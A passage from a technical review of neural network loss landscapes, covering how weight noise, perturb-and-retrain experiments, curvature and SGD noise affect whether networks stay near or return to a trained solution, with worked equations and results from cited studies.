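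|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total length of the noise (1) | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Noise per weight (0.01) | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Noise relative to the weights (10%) | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

A wider layer tolerates noise better only when the total length of the noise vector is fixed. When the noise per weight is fixed, the wider layer does worse, so the sum of the layer's curvatures increases with width.

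Very wide networks can also tolerate a far larger, non-random disturbance. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) averaged the weights of two independently trained image classifiers without first matching up their neurons. This halves the weights of one network and adds a disturbance of about the same size. On CIFAR-10, the average of two VGG-11 networks at 16 times the normal width lost about 1.3 percentage points of accuracy, and the average of two ResNet-20 networks at 32 times the normal width lost about 2.7. Shuffling the neurons at random made little difference. In wide networks, each layer of one network barely responded to the other network's signals, so the two computations interfered little with each other.

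The low barriers required fairly strong weight decay, and with a weaker setting the barriers were large. The loss barrier also approached zero only after Ito and colleagues readjusted the confidence of the averaged network's outputs. Still, the result makes it harder to treat a low barrier as evidence of shared training, since two very wide networks trained separately can have almost no barrier between them.

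### Perturbations that improve a task

Noise can also make a pretrained language model better at a task. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made 500 copies each of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to every weight. They tested the copies on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers into an equation that equals a target.

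| Copies that match or beat the original | 0.5 billion weights | 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0% | 64% |
| Countdown | 8% | 60% |

The noise per weight was the same for every model, so the total length of the noise grew from about 110 units in the smallest model to about 890 in the largest. The trend therefore can't be due to a fixed length of noise being spread over more weights in larger models.

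These shares overstate how often noise helps. If noise changed a few answers at random and was as likely to correct one as to spoil one, slightly more than half of the copies would match or beat the original. So the rise to about 60% mostly shows that the noise stopped doing harm. The share of copies that gain at least 5% in accuracy also rises steadily with model size, which is better evidence of real improvement.

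Some of the gains also carry over to new questions. Gan and Isola made 3,000 perturbed copies of a model with 3 billion weights, selected the 50 that did best on 200 training questions, and combined their answers to the GSM8K test questions by vote. This gave 86.7% accuracy. Questions that the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format contributed 19.0 percentage points of that, and questions it had got wrong contributed 12.3. Voting accounts for part of the gain, since the single best copy did considerably worse than the combined 50.

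Most perturbations that improve a model help on some tasks but not others. When Gan and Isola ranked 500 perturbed copies on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry, copies that ranked high on one task often ranked low on another. The rankings agreed less in larger models. This is consistent with how pretraining minimizes the average loss over many kinds of text, since a perturbation can leave that average almost unchanged while raising accuracy on one task and lowering it on another.

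They reproduced the effect in a small network that predicts the next value of a curve. After training on a mixture of waves, lines and other shapes, some perturbed copies continued a test line much better than the original did. After training on lines alone, the original was already nearly perfect, so noise did not improve it. Without any training, noise of the same size hardly changed the predictions, and no copy came close to the line.

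A perturbed model can therefore keep its overall loss and still give different outputs. In the region where scores stay flat, Chen and colleagues found that the models often reworded their solutions but reached the same final answer. This flat region depends on scoring each answer as right or wrong. When they used scores based on the probabilities that the model assigns, the flat region disappeared and performance changed smoothly with the noise.

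### Longer training and the choice of optimizer

Larger models tolerate noise better, but a model of a given size appears to tolerate it less the longer it trains. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) added Gaussian noise of fixed size to models pretrained on different numbers of tokens. The resulting rise in perplexity (the exponential of the loss) grew steadily with the number of pretraining tokens.

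The unperturbed model keeps improving as pretraining continues, so at first the perturbed model improves too. Eventually the growing damage from the noise outweighs this improvement, and further pretraining makes the perturbed model worse. This happens after fewer tokens when the noise is larger, and may happen only at very large token budgets when it is small.

Tolerance also depends on the optimizer. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, measured it in 72 language models with 30 to 600 million weights, trained on 5 to 2,560 tokens per weight. They trained half with AdamW and half with Muon, a newer optimizer that rescales each weight matrix's update to be equally strong in all singular directions. For each combination of model size and token budget, they kept the model with the lowest loss.

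The noise in each weight matrix was set to a fraction $\delta$ of that matrix's size. The experiment measured the $\delta$ that raised the loss on unseen text by 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2 nats, averaging over three draws of noise. A rise of 0.05 nats lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct next token by about 5%, and a rise of 0.1 nats lowers it by about 10%.

The AdamW model tolerated more noise than the Muon model in all 36 combinations of size and budget and at all three thresholds, by a median factor of 1.4. By the quadratic formula, this corresponds to about half the rise in loss at equal noise. The Muon models had lower loss before the perturbation, so a minimum with lower loss can be more fragile. With enough noise and pretraining, the AdamW model ends up with the lower loss. Among models with 100 million weights, this happened after 5% noise for those pretrained on at least 160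 tokens per weight, and after 20% noise for those pretrained on at least 10 tokens per weight.

Li, Gai and colleagues found that models tended to tolerate more noise when their outputs had a higher margin-to-spread ratio. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. The ratio is the correct token's logit minus the mean logit of the incorrect tokens, divided by the standard deviation of the incorrect tokens' logits. For each model, they took the median ratio over the tokens it predicted correctly. Across the 72 models, this median had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the tolerated noise at both the 0.05 and 0.1 thresholds. The correlation was higher among models trained with the same optimizer, at 0.87 to 0.89 for AdamW and 0.92 to 0.93 for Muon.

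The ratio is less reliable for comparing optimizers. At small token budgets it is higher for Muon models, even though AdamW models tolerate more noise at every budget, so something other than the ratio must contribute to the difference in tolerance.

A simple model suggests why more training data might reduce tolerance. Li, Gai and colleagues trained a single weight matrix to store associations between random vectors. Retrieving one association also brings up faint traces of all the others, and these traces spread out the scores of the wrong answers. After a single step of gradient descent, with many associations stored, the margin-to-spread ratio is approximately

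$$\sqrt{d/\gamma},$$

where $d$ is the dimension of the vectors and $\gamma$ the number of associations per dimension. Storing four times as many associations halves the ratio. It also fell with the number of associations after 10,000 training steps. If a language model stores more and more facts in a fixed number of weights, the same crowding could make it more sensitive to noise, though pretraining on more text is only loosely comparable to adding random associations.

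### Estimating the volume of the region

Noise of a single size shows how much the network tolerates on average, but not how large the surrounding region is. To estimate its size, Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measured how far the weights can move in a random direction before the network's output probabilities differ from the originals by an average KL divergence of more than 0.01 nats. KL divergence measures the difference between two sets of probabilities and is zero when they are identical.

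If the distance in direction $u$ is $r(u)$ and there are $n$ weights, the volume is proportional to the average of $r(u)^n$ over all directions. Averaging over a random sample of directions gives an unbiased estimate, but that estimate is almost certain to be far too small, because the sample will almost never include the few directions that contribute most of the volume.

Suppose the region is an ellipsoid that extends 1 unit along half of its axes and 100 units along the other half. A step in a random direction has components along all the axes, and the short ones limit it to about 1.4 units before it leaves the region. But the volume depends on the geometric mean of the axes, which is 10. With a million weights, treating the region as a ball of radius 1.4 underestimates the volume by a factor of about $10^{850{,}000}$. Random probing mostly measures the steep directions and gives little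 information about how far the flat ones extend.

Scherlis and Belrose reduced the error by using the running gradient statistics that Adam already collects to sample flatter directions more often. They then estimated that weights drawn at random from the starting distribution of Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million weights, have about a 1 in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$ chance of landing in the region around its trained weights. This chance depends on both the region's size and its distance from typical starting weights. The estimate is likely too low, and there is no exact value to check it against.

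For Pythia 31M, the volume grew roughly as the KL limit raised to the power $n/2$, as it would if the divergence were exactly quadratic. This supports using the quadratic formula for small random perturbations, at least for this model.

The estimated volume shrank throughout most of Pythia's training, first quickly and then more slowly. This agrees with Springer and colleagues' finding that sensitivity grows with pretraining. However, Chen and colleagues report that the region of stable scores widens as pretraining continues, which they attribute to SGD noise's tendency to favour flatter minima.

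The different measures may explain the disagreement. KL divergence and perplexity register every shift in the output probabilities, while Chen and colleagues count only whether an answer is still correct. If training increases the correct answer's lead over the alternatives, the model can still answer correctly after larger shifts in probability. Testing this explanation would require applying both kinds of measure to the same series of checkpoints.

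### Training for noise tolerance

Noise tolerance can be trained. At each step, the experimenter adds fresh noise to the weights, computes the gradient at the perturbed weights and applies the resulting update to the original ones. This lowers the average loss under noise, which by the quadratic formula is

$$L(\theta)+\tfrac12\,\sigma^2\sum_k h_k .$$

Training therefore penalises the sum of the curvatures. In the model with output $w_1w_2$ and target 1, this penalty selects one point on the curve of zero-loss solutions. Noise of 0.1 per weight gives an average loss of about 0.021 at $(2,0.5)$ and 0.010 at $(1,1)$, so training moves the weights towards $(1,1)$.

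In *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026) added noise to the weights of trained image classifiers without retraining them, because some low-power chips store weights as physical quantities that are never exact. They scaled the noise to the largest weight in each filter, the group of incoming weights that a neuron applies across the image. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, gave the following test accuracies.

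| Noise at test time | Trained without noise | Trained with noise of 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.3% | 77.1% |
| 0.02 | 77.2% | 76.2% |
| 0.05 | 56.2% | 71.0% |
| 0.07 | 47.1% | 61.4% |

Training with noise lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points when the test had no noise and raised it by about 14 points at the highest noise level. At every nonzero test level, training with somewhat more noise than the test used gave the highest accuracy, but the advantage over training with the same amount was often small. At a test level of 0.07, it was 2 points, while accuracy varied by nearly 3 points between draws of noise.

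Jacobson and colleagues also tried sharpness-aware minimization, which moves the weights uphill along the gradient before computing each update, so it trains against a chosen perturbation instead of a random one. Networks trained this way tolerated small random noise better than networks trained with random noise, but the method worked poorly for large noise because the gradient can nearly vanish far from the original weights. Gradually increasing the perturbation during training reduced this problem.

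Noise training also works for small language models. Chen and colleagues pretrained a GPT-2 model with 127 million weights, adding noise of 0.01 per weight. It learned more slowly at first than a model trained without noise, then closed most of the gap. After training, it tolerated much more noise than the other model and lost less of its earlier ability when fine-tuned on new data.

### Whether flatness depends on the choice of weights

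Rescaling the weights of a ReLU network changes the curvature of the loss but not the function that the network computes. Scherlis and Belrose cite Dinh and colleagues (2017), who use this kind of rescaling to construct counterexamples to the idea that flat minima generalise better. The same objection applies to noise tolerance.

Suppose the two-neuron network A, with $w=(1,3)$ and $v=(2,-1)$, fits a single training example with input 1, and the loss is half the squared error. The curvatures then sum to $1^2+3^2+2^2+1^2=15$, and noise of 0.01 per weight raises the loss by 0.00075. Rescaling the network to $w=(10,30)$ and $v=(0.2,-0.1)$ increases the sum to about 1,000, so the same noise raises the loss by 0.05, or 67 times as much.

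If the noise is instead 1% of the typical weight in its layer, the loss rises by 0.0025 in both versions. But scaling the noise by layer only partly solves the problem, because one can rescale each ReLU neuron separately. Multiplying only the first neuron's incoming weight by ten and dividing its outgoing weight by ten gives $w=(10,3)$ and $v=(0.2,-1)$. The outputs are again unchanged, but noise of 1% per layer now raises the loss by 0.0057. If the noise were proportional to each weight, such rescalings would not change its effect, but weights of zero would get no noise.

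The objection affects some of the measurements more than others. Li, Gai and colleagues scaled the noise to each weight matrix, so rescaling a whole matrix can't by itself change their result. Jacobson and colleagues scaled it to each filter to imitate analog chips, so simple rescaling can't reduce its effect there either. Gan and Isola, and Chen and colleagues, used the same absolute noise for every weight, so some of the difference they found between small and large models could come from differences in typical weight size. Weight decay makes extreme cases less likely in practice because it pushes a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights towards balance.

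### Noise tolerance and recovery

These measurements don't show whether further training would undo the noise. In the network with a million weights, random noise 10 units long raises the loss by about 0.05. Plain gradient descent would remove the part of the noise along the 100 steep directions, which is about 0.1 units long. The loss would return to its old value, but the weights would still be 9.9995 units from their values before the noise.

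A step of 0.1 along a single steep direction also raises the loss by 0.05, but gradient descent would reverse it completely. Because the loss rises by the same amount in both cases, the rise can't be used to determine whether further training would remove a perturbation or leave it almost intact. That requires resuming training and then measuring both the loss and the distance to the original weights.

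## Experiments that perturb a converged network and train it again

In 2017, Liao and Poggio published an early direct test of whether a perturbed network returns to its old minimum when trained further. Other groups ran related experiments over the next few years. The networks in these experiments were tiny by current standards, and several of the groups trained without weight decay, which could have pulled the weights back along flat directions.

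Perturbing a converged network and training it again shows whether the loss recovers and how far the final weights are from the old ones. The loss can also recover in a different basin, so checking whether the network returned to its old one requires at least measuring the loss barrier between the old and new networks. Checking whether the internal representation is the same requires a comparison such as CKA. The early experiments mostly lacked these tests, which Kwok and colleagues later applied together to perturbed training runs.

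### Four copies of one trained classifier

Liao and Poggio trained their classifier of 188,810 weights on CIFAR-10 for 60 epochs of SGD. They then ran 400 epochs of full-batch gradient descent, which computes the slope of the loss on all 50,000 training images at every step, to get as close to a minimum as possible. By then the network classified every training image correctly.

Next, they added Gaussian noise to each layer's weights, with a standard deviation equal to 10% of the spread of the weights in that layer, and trained for another 200 epochs with full-batch gradient descent. They did this four times, with fresh noise each time.

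Full-batch descent has no SGD noise, so any difference between the four results must come from the perturbation. In a separate experiment, Liao and Poggio started groups of eight SGD runs from one network, four from its exact weights and four after adding 1% noise. Even the runs without added noise almost always took slightly different paths.

After full-batch retraining, the four perturbed copies again had zero training error and negligible training loss, but their weights had not returned to their values before the perturbation. Liao and Poggio plotted the weights during retraining with multidimensional scaling, which places points on a flat map so that the distances between them match the original distances as closely as possible. The four paths ended at different points on the map.

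These maps show that the copies did not merge, but not how far apart they were, because the method rescales the points to fit the page. The size of the noise gives a rough estimate of the distance. If the weights in each layer average about zero, noise of 10% moves each copy by a tenth of the length of its weight vector. Independent random directions in a space with so many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the copies start out about 14% of that length from one another. If retraining removes only the noise along directions in which the loss rises steeply, the copies should end up nearly as far apart as they began.

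Liao and Poggio also computed, for each pair of copies, how often one was right when the other was right and how often it was wrong when the other was wrong. Two identical networks would score 100% on both measures. The paper's SGD-trained classifiers got about 32% of test images wrong, so if two such networks made unrelated mistakes, one would be wrong on only about 32% of the images that the other got wrong. Liao and Poggio concluded that the copies had become different models, "although a little similar". All four copies fitted every training image, so their answers could differ only on other images. One would expect this if the remaining displacements lay along directions that are flat for the training data.

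Much weaker noise gave the same result. In another set of four runs, the noise had a standard deviation of 1% of the average size of the weights. The training error stayed at zero after the perturbation and throughout 400 further epochs, but the copies still did not converge to the same weights.

Liao and Poggio nevertheless pictured retraining as a return to the floor of the same basin. Their best evidence comes from interpolating between the weights of two retrained copies. Although the copies were different solutions, the networks on the straight line between them had no higher error than the copies themselves, and some had slightly lower error. This fits a basin with a broad floor.

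But this test covered only one pair of networks, and both were retrained copies. It did not measure the barrier between a retrained copy and the original network, which would have to be low if the copy had returned to the old basin. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) did measure distance to the original, and reports that networks steered away from a trained solution came no closer to it when retrained with SGD.

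Liao and Poggio found barriers between networks that had separated very early in training, and after adding noise as large as the spread of the weights. They also considered a more complicated "basin-fractal" picture, in which each basin contains smaller basins with barriers between them at every level of error. They preferred simple basins because they found no barriers after smaller perturbations, but acknowledged that barriers at low loss might be too small to notice.

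### Repeated kicks

Poggio and colleagues predicted that displacements along flat directions would accumulate. To test this, they perturbed networks repeatedly, training them after each perturbation until the training error returned to zero.

Poggio and colleagues first perturbed a linear model that fits a polynomial of degree 39 to nine points on a sine wave. The model's weights are the polynomial's 40 coefficients. Nine points can fix at most nine combinations of these weights, so the loss is flat along at least 31 directions in weight space. They trained the model with the square loss for 10 million steps. During the first half, they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.45 to every weight once every 120,000 steps. They averaged the results over 29 repetitions.

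The weights received 41 kicks in total. Each kick moved them about 2.5 units along the flat directions. If these displacements add up as a random walk, the net displacement is about $2.5\times\sqrt{41}\approx16$ units. The second half of the run had five million steps without noise, but no amount of extra training could have brought the weights back along the flat directions.

As predicted, the training error returned to zero after each kick, while the weights grew and the test error rose. The fitted curve still passes through all nine points, but its shape between them changes with every kick. The test error is a poor guide to how much damage the kicks would do in a realistic problem, because the sine wave completes eight cycles over the interval. That leaves about one training point per cycle, too few to learn the wave even without noise. The run without kicks is also not a matched control,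 since it used a polynomial of degree 30 and only 250,000 steps.

The deep version used a five-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, trained by full-batch gradient descent with cross-entropy loss and without weight decay or data augmentation. It reached zero training error after about 1,800 epochs. From then until epoch 7,500, Poggio and colleagues added noise to the weights every 100 epochs, with a standard deviation equal to a quarter of the spread of each layer's weights. A control run had no perturbations.

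After each perturbation, the training loss returned to its earlier level and the weights grew, as predicted. The test loss kept rising. Poggio and colleagues caution that the share of misclassified test images does not necessarily rise with it, because a network can become more confident in the same wrong answers.

Weight growth is weak evidence here, partly because cross-entropy makes weights grow even without kicks. *Theory of Deep Learning III* (Poggio, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2018), an earlier account of the experiment, also reports that the CIFAR-10 networks kept batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's weighted sums to a standard mean and spread. Where it follows a layer, doubling all of that layer's weights leaves the output unchanged, so the weights can grow without changing what the network computes.

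The deep experiment also can't test whether displacements grow with the square root of the number of kicks unless every kick was the same size. Suppose retraining removes almost none of the noise. If each of the roughly 57 kicks was the same size as the first, the weight vector would become about 2.1 times as long. If each was a quarter of the weights' current spread, later kicks would be larger, and the vector would become about 5.6 times as long. The training loss could recover after every kick in both cases, so its recovery is poor evidence that the weights have stayed near their old values.

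### A student that leaves a perfect solution

In these experiments, the perturbed networks fitted the training data again. In *Random Teachers are Good Teachers*, Sarnthein, Bachmann and colleagues (2023) trained one network to imitate another and found that a tiny displacement can also lead training from a perfect solution to a worse one.

In distillation, a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network. The teacher is usually already trained, but Sarnthein and colleagues used an untrained one with random weights. The loss measured the difference between the student's outputs and the teacher's, so the teacher's weights were a global minimum. The student started almost exactly at this minimum, with the teacher's weights and about one part in ten billion of new random weights mixed in.

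The student moved to a different local minimum instead of returning to the teacher's weights. There it imitated the teacher less well than an exact copy of those weights would have. The loss rose visibly along the straight line between the student's weights and the teacher's. This barrier was lower than the one for students that started from independent random weights, but it was clear enough to rule out a shared convex basin.

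The student's internal representation had changed too. To measure its usefulness, Sarnthein and colleagues froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its internal responses to CIFAR-10 images. For a ResNet-18, the classifier reached 46.0% accuracy with the student's responses, compared with 35.5% with the teacher's. For a VGG-11, the figures were 52.0% and 36.6%. Raw pixels gave 39.0%, so the student had learned something about images even though neither network had seen a label.

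It is less clear how far the student moved. Sarnthein and colleagues write that it "moved considerably", but in a distance-preserving plot they found that it stayed comparatively close to its starting point. A fairly short move was apparently enough to reach another minimum.

Sarnthein and colleagues used Adam, which may have helped because its rescaling can turn even a very gentle slope into steps of ordinary size. But Adam can't be the whole explanation, because training hardly got started when they used the trained student as a new teacher and repeated the procedure. The shape of the loss around each minimum must also matter. Around the random teacher, the loss rose steeply on one side and only gradually on the other, where it then fell again towards the student's minimum.

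Sarnthein and colleagues did find linearly connected networks, but only at a later stage. They trained each of three trained ResNet-18 students on labelled CIFAR-10 images five times, with the data in a different order each time. The resulting networks had almost no barrier between them, whereas networks trained from the random teacher's weights had a much larger one. Learning to imitate a random network had therefore moved the student to a point from which different SGD runs ended in roughly the same basin. The experiment shows that a network can leave a minimum after a tiny displacement, though a random teacher is a very unusual minimum and may be a poor model of a network that has converged on real data.

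### One flipped sign

Changing one weight can prevent a very small network from recovering. In *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, Springer and Kenyon (2020) studied a network with only 25 weights that had to predict the next state of a grid of live and dead cells. In the Game of Life, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three, and every other cell is dead in the next step.

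Springer and Kenyon made 128 copies of a network that had learned the rule perfectly, reversed the sign of one randomly chosen weight in each copy, and trained the copies again. About 90% failed to relearn the rule. Only about 4.7% of networks of this size learned it perfectly from random weights.

The same change did much less harm at the start of training. When they flipped one sign in the successful network's initial weights, only about 20% of the copies failed, and it took four to six flips for more than half to fail. A solved network with one flipped sign succeeded only about 10% of the time, far less often than the untrained network it came from. That was not much better than random weights, although the random networks trained for 100 epochs and the perturbed ones for only 50.

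A solution that Springer and Kenyon constructed by hand shows how one sign can block learning. For each cell, let $n$ be the number of live neighbours and $c$ be 1 if the cell is alive and 0 if it is dead. Two neurons compute

$$a=\mathrm{ReLU}(n+0.1c-3),\qquad b=\mathrm{ReLU}(n+c-2),$$

and a third combines them as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-10a+b)$, which is 1 if the cell will be alive and 0 if it will be dead. A live cell with two live neighbours has $a=0$ and $b=1$, so the result is 1 and it survives. With four live neighbours, $a=1.1$ and $b=3$, so the sum is −8, the ReLU turns it into 0 and the cell dies.

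Flipping the sign of the weight on $b$ changes the sum to $-10a-b$, which is never positive, so the third neuron returns 0 for every cell. Its ReLU then has zero slope, so the gradient is zero for all the weights before it and gradient descent can't change them. Training can only adjust the constant in the output layer, so the network gives the same prediction for every cell however long it trains.

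Small random changes to all the solved weights, by contrast, had little effect. Springer and Kenyon argue that sign flips are not large changes because the solved weights are typically small, but elsewhere they attribute the solution's tolerance of small noise to the magnitude of those weights, so it is unclear how the two perturbations compare in size. They are still very different in kind, because each flip moves a single weight by twice its magnitude, while the noise slightly changes every weight.

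The result may also depend on the network having only as many neurons as the task requires. Networks with three times as many filters learned the rule more than half the time when trained from random weights. Springer and Kenyon ran the flip experiment only on the smallest network, so it gives little reason to expect that flipping a single sign would matter in a large one.

### A letter written into the initial weights

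Marking the weights before training can also show how much training leaves unchanged. Jesus, Antunes and colleagues (2020) did this in *Effect of the initial configuration of weights on the training and function*, using networks that classified images of handwritten symbols. They set some of the weights in the grid between two hidden layers to zero, so that the remaining random weights formed the letter "a".

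With 512 neurons in each hidden layer, the letter marked in the weights was still clearly visible after 1,000 epochs of SGD. It didn't keep training from finding a good solution, since marked and unmarked networks reached about the same loss. Most weights had changed very little, and those that started with large values tended to grow in the same direction.

With 256 neurons, the letter faded and eventually vanished. But this network's training also failed. Its loss fell for a long time, then shot up and did not recover, and the weights changed most when the loss shot up. Networks with fewer than about 300 neurons per layer were prone to this failure, while wider ones stayed stable. The narrower network therefore doesn't show that successful training erases the initial weights.

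Jesus and colleagues never saw a network reach a good minimum far from its starting point, and they suggested that SGD can find good minima only nearby. But their networks had only two hidden layers, and they trained them all at a learning rate of 0.1. They attributed the sudden failures to overshooting, which a lower learning rate might have prevented.

Weight decay could also have changed the outcome. Sarnthein and colleagues used a decay of 0.0001 when they trained classifiers on labelled images. At a learning rate of 0.1, that decay would have shrunk the direct contribution of the initial weights by a factor of more than 100,000 over the roughly 1.2 million steps that Jesus and colleagues ran. The letter could then have survived only if the gradients had kept restoring it.

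## Displacing a network along flat directions and resuming training

Two more recent studies moved networks along chosen low-loss paths, rather than adding random noise, and then resumed training. In the December 2025 study, training returned image classifiers to the nearest end of the path. In the September 2026 study, small memory networks stayed close to their new positions.

### Image classifiers that slid back along a path

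In *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) trained copies of a Wide ResNet, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, starting each from different random weights. They connected pairs of trained networks using the method of Draxler and colleagues, which adjusts a chain of intermediate networks until the loss is low along the whole chain.

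The resulting paths had no loss barrier, and the loss was often slightly lower inside the path than at its ends. But the largest curvature and the sum of all curvatures both rose sharply away from the ends, and on the path where a larger part of the spectrum was estimated, all of that part shifted upward. The falling loss doesn't explain this rise, because the loss dropped only between the first and second networks in the chain and then stayed about level, while the curvature kept rising.

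Di Carlo and colleagues next placed networks at various points along a path and trained them. Ordinary SGD drifted off the path, so they moved the weights back to the nearest point on it after every 15 steps. Doing this after every step would have removed the effect they wanted to measure, because SGD noise takes several steps to push the weights up the sides of the valley.

Under this confinement, the networks moved back to the nearest end of the path, and those that started deeper inside took longer. Smaller batches and higher learning rates each sped up the return, even with time measured as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Both changes strengthen SGD noise, so the noise is the likely cause. Adam and SGD with momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next) brought the networks back faster than plain SGD.

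The loss rises slightly along the last part of the path, but the networks still moved up this slope. Gradient descent without noise would have moved them down it.

### How curvature and noise produce a force

Di Carlo and colleagues explain the return with a model that has two coordinates. Let $y$ be the position along the path and $x$ the displacement in one steep direction across it, with the loss

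$$V(x,y)=\tfrac12\,g(y)\,x^2 .$$

Here $g(y)$ is the curvature across the valley at position $y$. The loss is zero everywhere on the valley floor, where $x=0$, so a network on the floor doesn't move unless there is noise. With random noise of strength $T$ in both coordinates,

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-g(y)\,x+\text{noise},\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=-\tfrac12\,g'(y)\,x^2+\text{noise}.$$

Suppose $x$ fluctuates much faster than $y$ changes. At each position, $x^2$ then averages $T/g(y)$, because noise pushes the weights less far up steeper walls. Putting this average into the second equation gives

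$$\frac{dy}{dt}=-\frac T2\,\frac{g'(y)}{g(y)}+\text{noise}=-\frac{d}{dy}\Big[\frac T2\ln g(y)\Big]+\text{noise}.$$

The network therefore moves along the floor as if the floor's height were $\tfrac T2\ln g(y)$, and it tends to drift towards places with lower curvature. This is an entropic force, like the one that makes weights drift among zero-loss solutions. The paper mistakenly drops the factor ½ and gets $T\ln g(y)$, which doubles the force but doesn't change its direction.

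In the long run, the probability of finding the network at $y$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{g(y)}$. If the curvature is four times higher in the middle of the path than at the end, the network is twice as likely to be near the end as in a stretch of the same length in the middle. These odds multiply across independent steep directions, so with 20 directions that each have a fourfold rise, the odds in favor of the end are $2^{20}$, or about a million to one. Without the factor ½, they would be about a trillion to one.

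$T$ cancels out of these odds, so on a level floor the noise strength determines only how fast the network moves. If the loss varies along the floor, the noise strength also affects the odds, because a rise of $\Delta L$ lowers the probability by a factor of $e^{\Delta L/T}$. With 20 steep directions and a fourfold difference in curvature in each, the flatter place is still more likely if its loss is higher by less than $\tfrac T2\times20\times\ln4\approx13.9\,T$, which is about 0.014 for $T=0.001$.

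The model correctly predicts the direction of the effect but perhaps not its timing. $T$ is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, so on a level floor the return time should grow in proportion to the batch size. Di Carlo and colleagues found that it grew roughly exponentially in networks that started from the second position in the chain, possibly because these networks had to go uphill to reach the end. The time noise takes to carry a system up a slope can grow exponentially as the noise weakens.

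SGD responds to the curvature at the network's current weights, so, as Di Carlo and colleagues point out, the objection that rescaling a ReLU network changes its curvature doesn't apply here. Noise can even undo such a rescaling. According to *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025), the entropic forces of SGD break continuous symmetries such as rescaling but preserve discrete ones such as reordering the neurons.

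### Noise that favours sharper solutions

The two-coordinate model assumes that noise is equally strong in every direction, but SGD noise isn't. With square loss and random errors in the labels, the noise is stronger in steeper directions. The average of $x^2$ is then about the same everywhere, so the push depends on the sum of the curvatures instead of the sum of their logarithms.

Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, proved that SGD with label noise approaches a stationary point of the loss plus a penalty. At small learning rates, the penalty is

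$$\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{4B}\sum_k h_k,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\sigma$ the size of the label errors, $B$ the batch size and $h_k$ the curvatures. At larger learning rates, it weighs the largest curvatures more heavily.

Noise doesn't always lead to flatter solutions, though. In *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) argue that SGD tends toward solutions where the gradient varies least from batch to batch, and that these are the flattest ones only under special conditions. They solved the case of a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn. In this network, SGD reaches the flattest solution if the label errors are equally large in every output and unrelated to one another. Otherwise it can end at a much sharper one.

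A network with three weights is enough to show this. Let the input be a random number $x$ with variance 1, the hidden value $wx$ and the two outputs $awx$ and $bwx$. The correct outputs are $x$ and 0, so every solution has $a=1/w$ and $b=0$. The curvatures sum to $2w^2+1/w^2$, which is lowest, at about 2.8, when $w^2\approx0.71$. If the label errors have variances $s_1$ and $s_2$ in the two outputs, the average squared gradient is

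$$(s_1+s_2)\,w^2+\frac{s_1}{w^2}.$$

With equal variances, this expression is smallest at the same $w$ as the curvature. If the errors in the second output are ten times larger than those in the first, the minimum moves to $w^2\approx0.1$, where the curvatures sum to about 10.2. A large hidden value increases the expression more when the errors in the second output are large, so SGD shrinks $w$ and has to increase $a$ to compensate.

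Xu and colleagues found the same tendency in nonlinear networks, including recurrent networks and transformers. More uneven label noise led to sharper final solutions. When they switched from SGD to full-batch gradient descent partway through training, the drift towards sharper solutions stopped. Predicting which way SGD will move a network therefore requires knowing the structure of the noise, as well as whether curvature rises away from the ends of a path. In Di Carlo and colleagues' classifiers, the noise happened to push towards lower curvature.

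### Curvature between sibling runs

Two linearly connected networks can also have a region of higher curvature between them. Di Carlo and colleagues trained sibling networks, which share their training up to some epoch and then see the data in different orders. They measured the loss and the largest curvature along the straight line between the final networks. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the loss barrier shrank quickly as they made the split later. The curvature also peaked between the siblings, and this peak persisted at later splits than the barrier did. The pattern was similar for a ResNet-20 and a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100.

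They conclude that loss barriers matter most early in training and entropic forces matter more later. To compare the two, they divided the highest loss along the line by the lowest, and did the same for the curvature. A ratio suits curvature because its effect depends on its logarithm, but the effect of the loss depends on the difference between the two values. If the loss doubles from 0.001 to 0.002 and the curvatures in 20 steep directions also double, the two ratios are equal. In the two-coordinate model, the loss adds 0.001 to the effective height of the floor and the curvature adds about $6.9\,T$, so the curvature matters more only if $T$ is above about 0.00014.

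Di Carlo and colleagues did not train networks from points between the siblings, so for these pairs they measured a peak in curvature but did not measure whether it produces a force. If it does, two networks could share a basin by the usual barrier test even though SGD almost never moves from one to the other.

### Walking away from a solution while keeping its outputs

The second study took the opposite approach and deliberately moved networks away from a single trained solution. In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Ann Huang and colleagues describe a method for changing a network's weights while its outputs stay nearly the same. They start from a trained network, the anchor, and define a new loss as half the average squared difference between the current network's outputs and the anchor's on a fixed set of inputs. Each round of the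 walk has four steps:

1. Compute the curvature of this loss and find the flat directions. In one set of walks, a direction counted as flat if its curvature was below 0.1% of the largest.
2. Take a step along a flat direction.
3. Run a few steps of gradient descent on the new loss to bring the outputs back towards the anchor's.
4. Keep the new weights if the loss is below a set ceiling. Otherwise, undo the step and try a smaller one.

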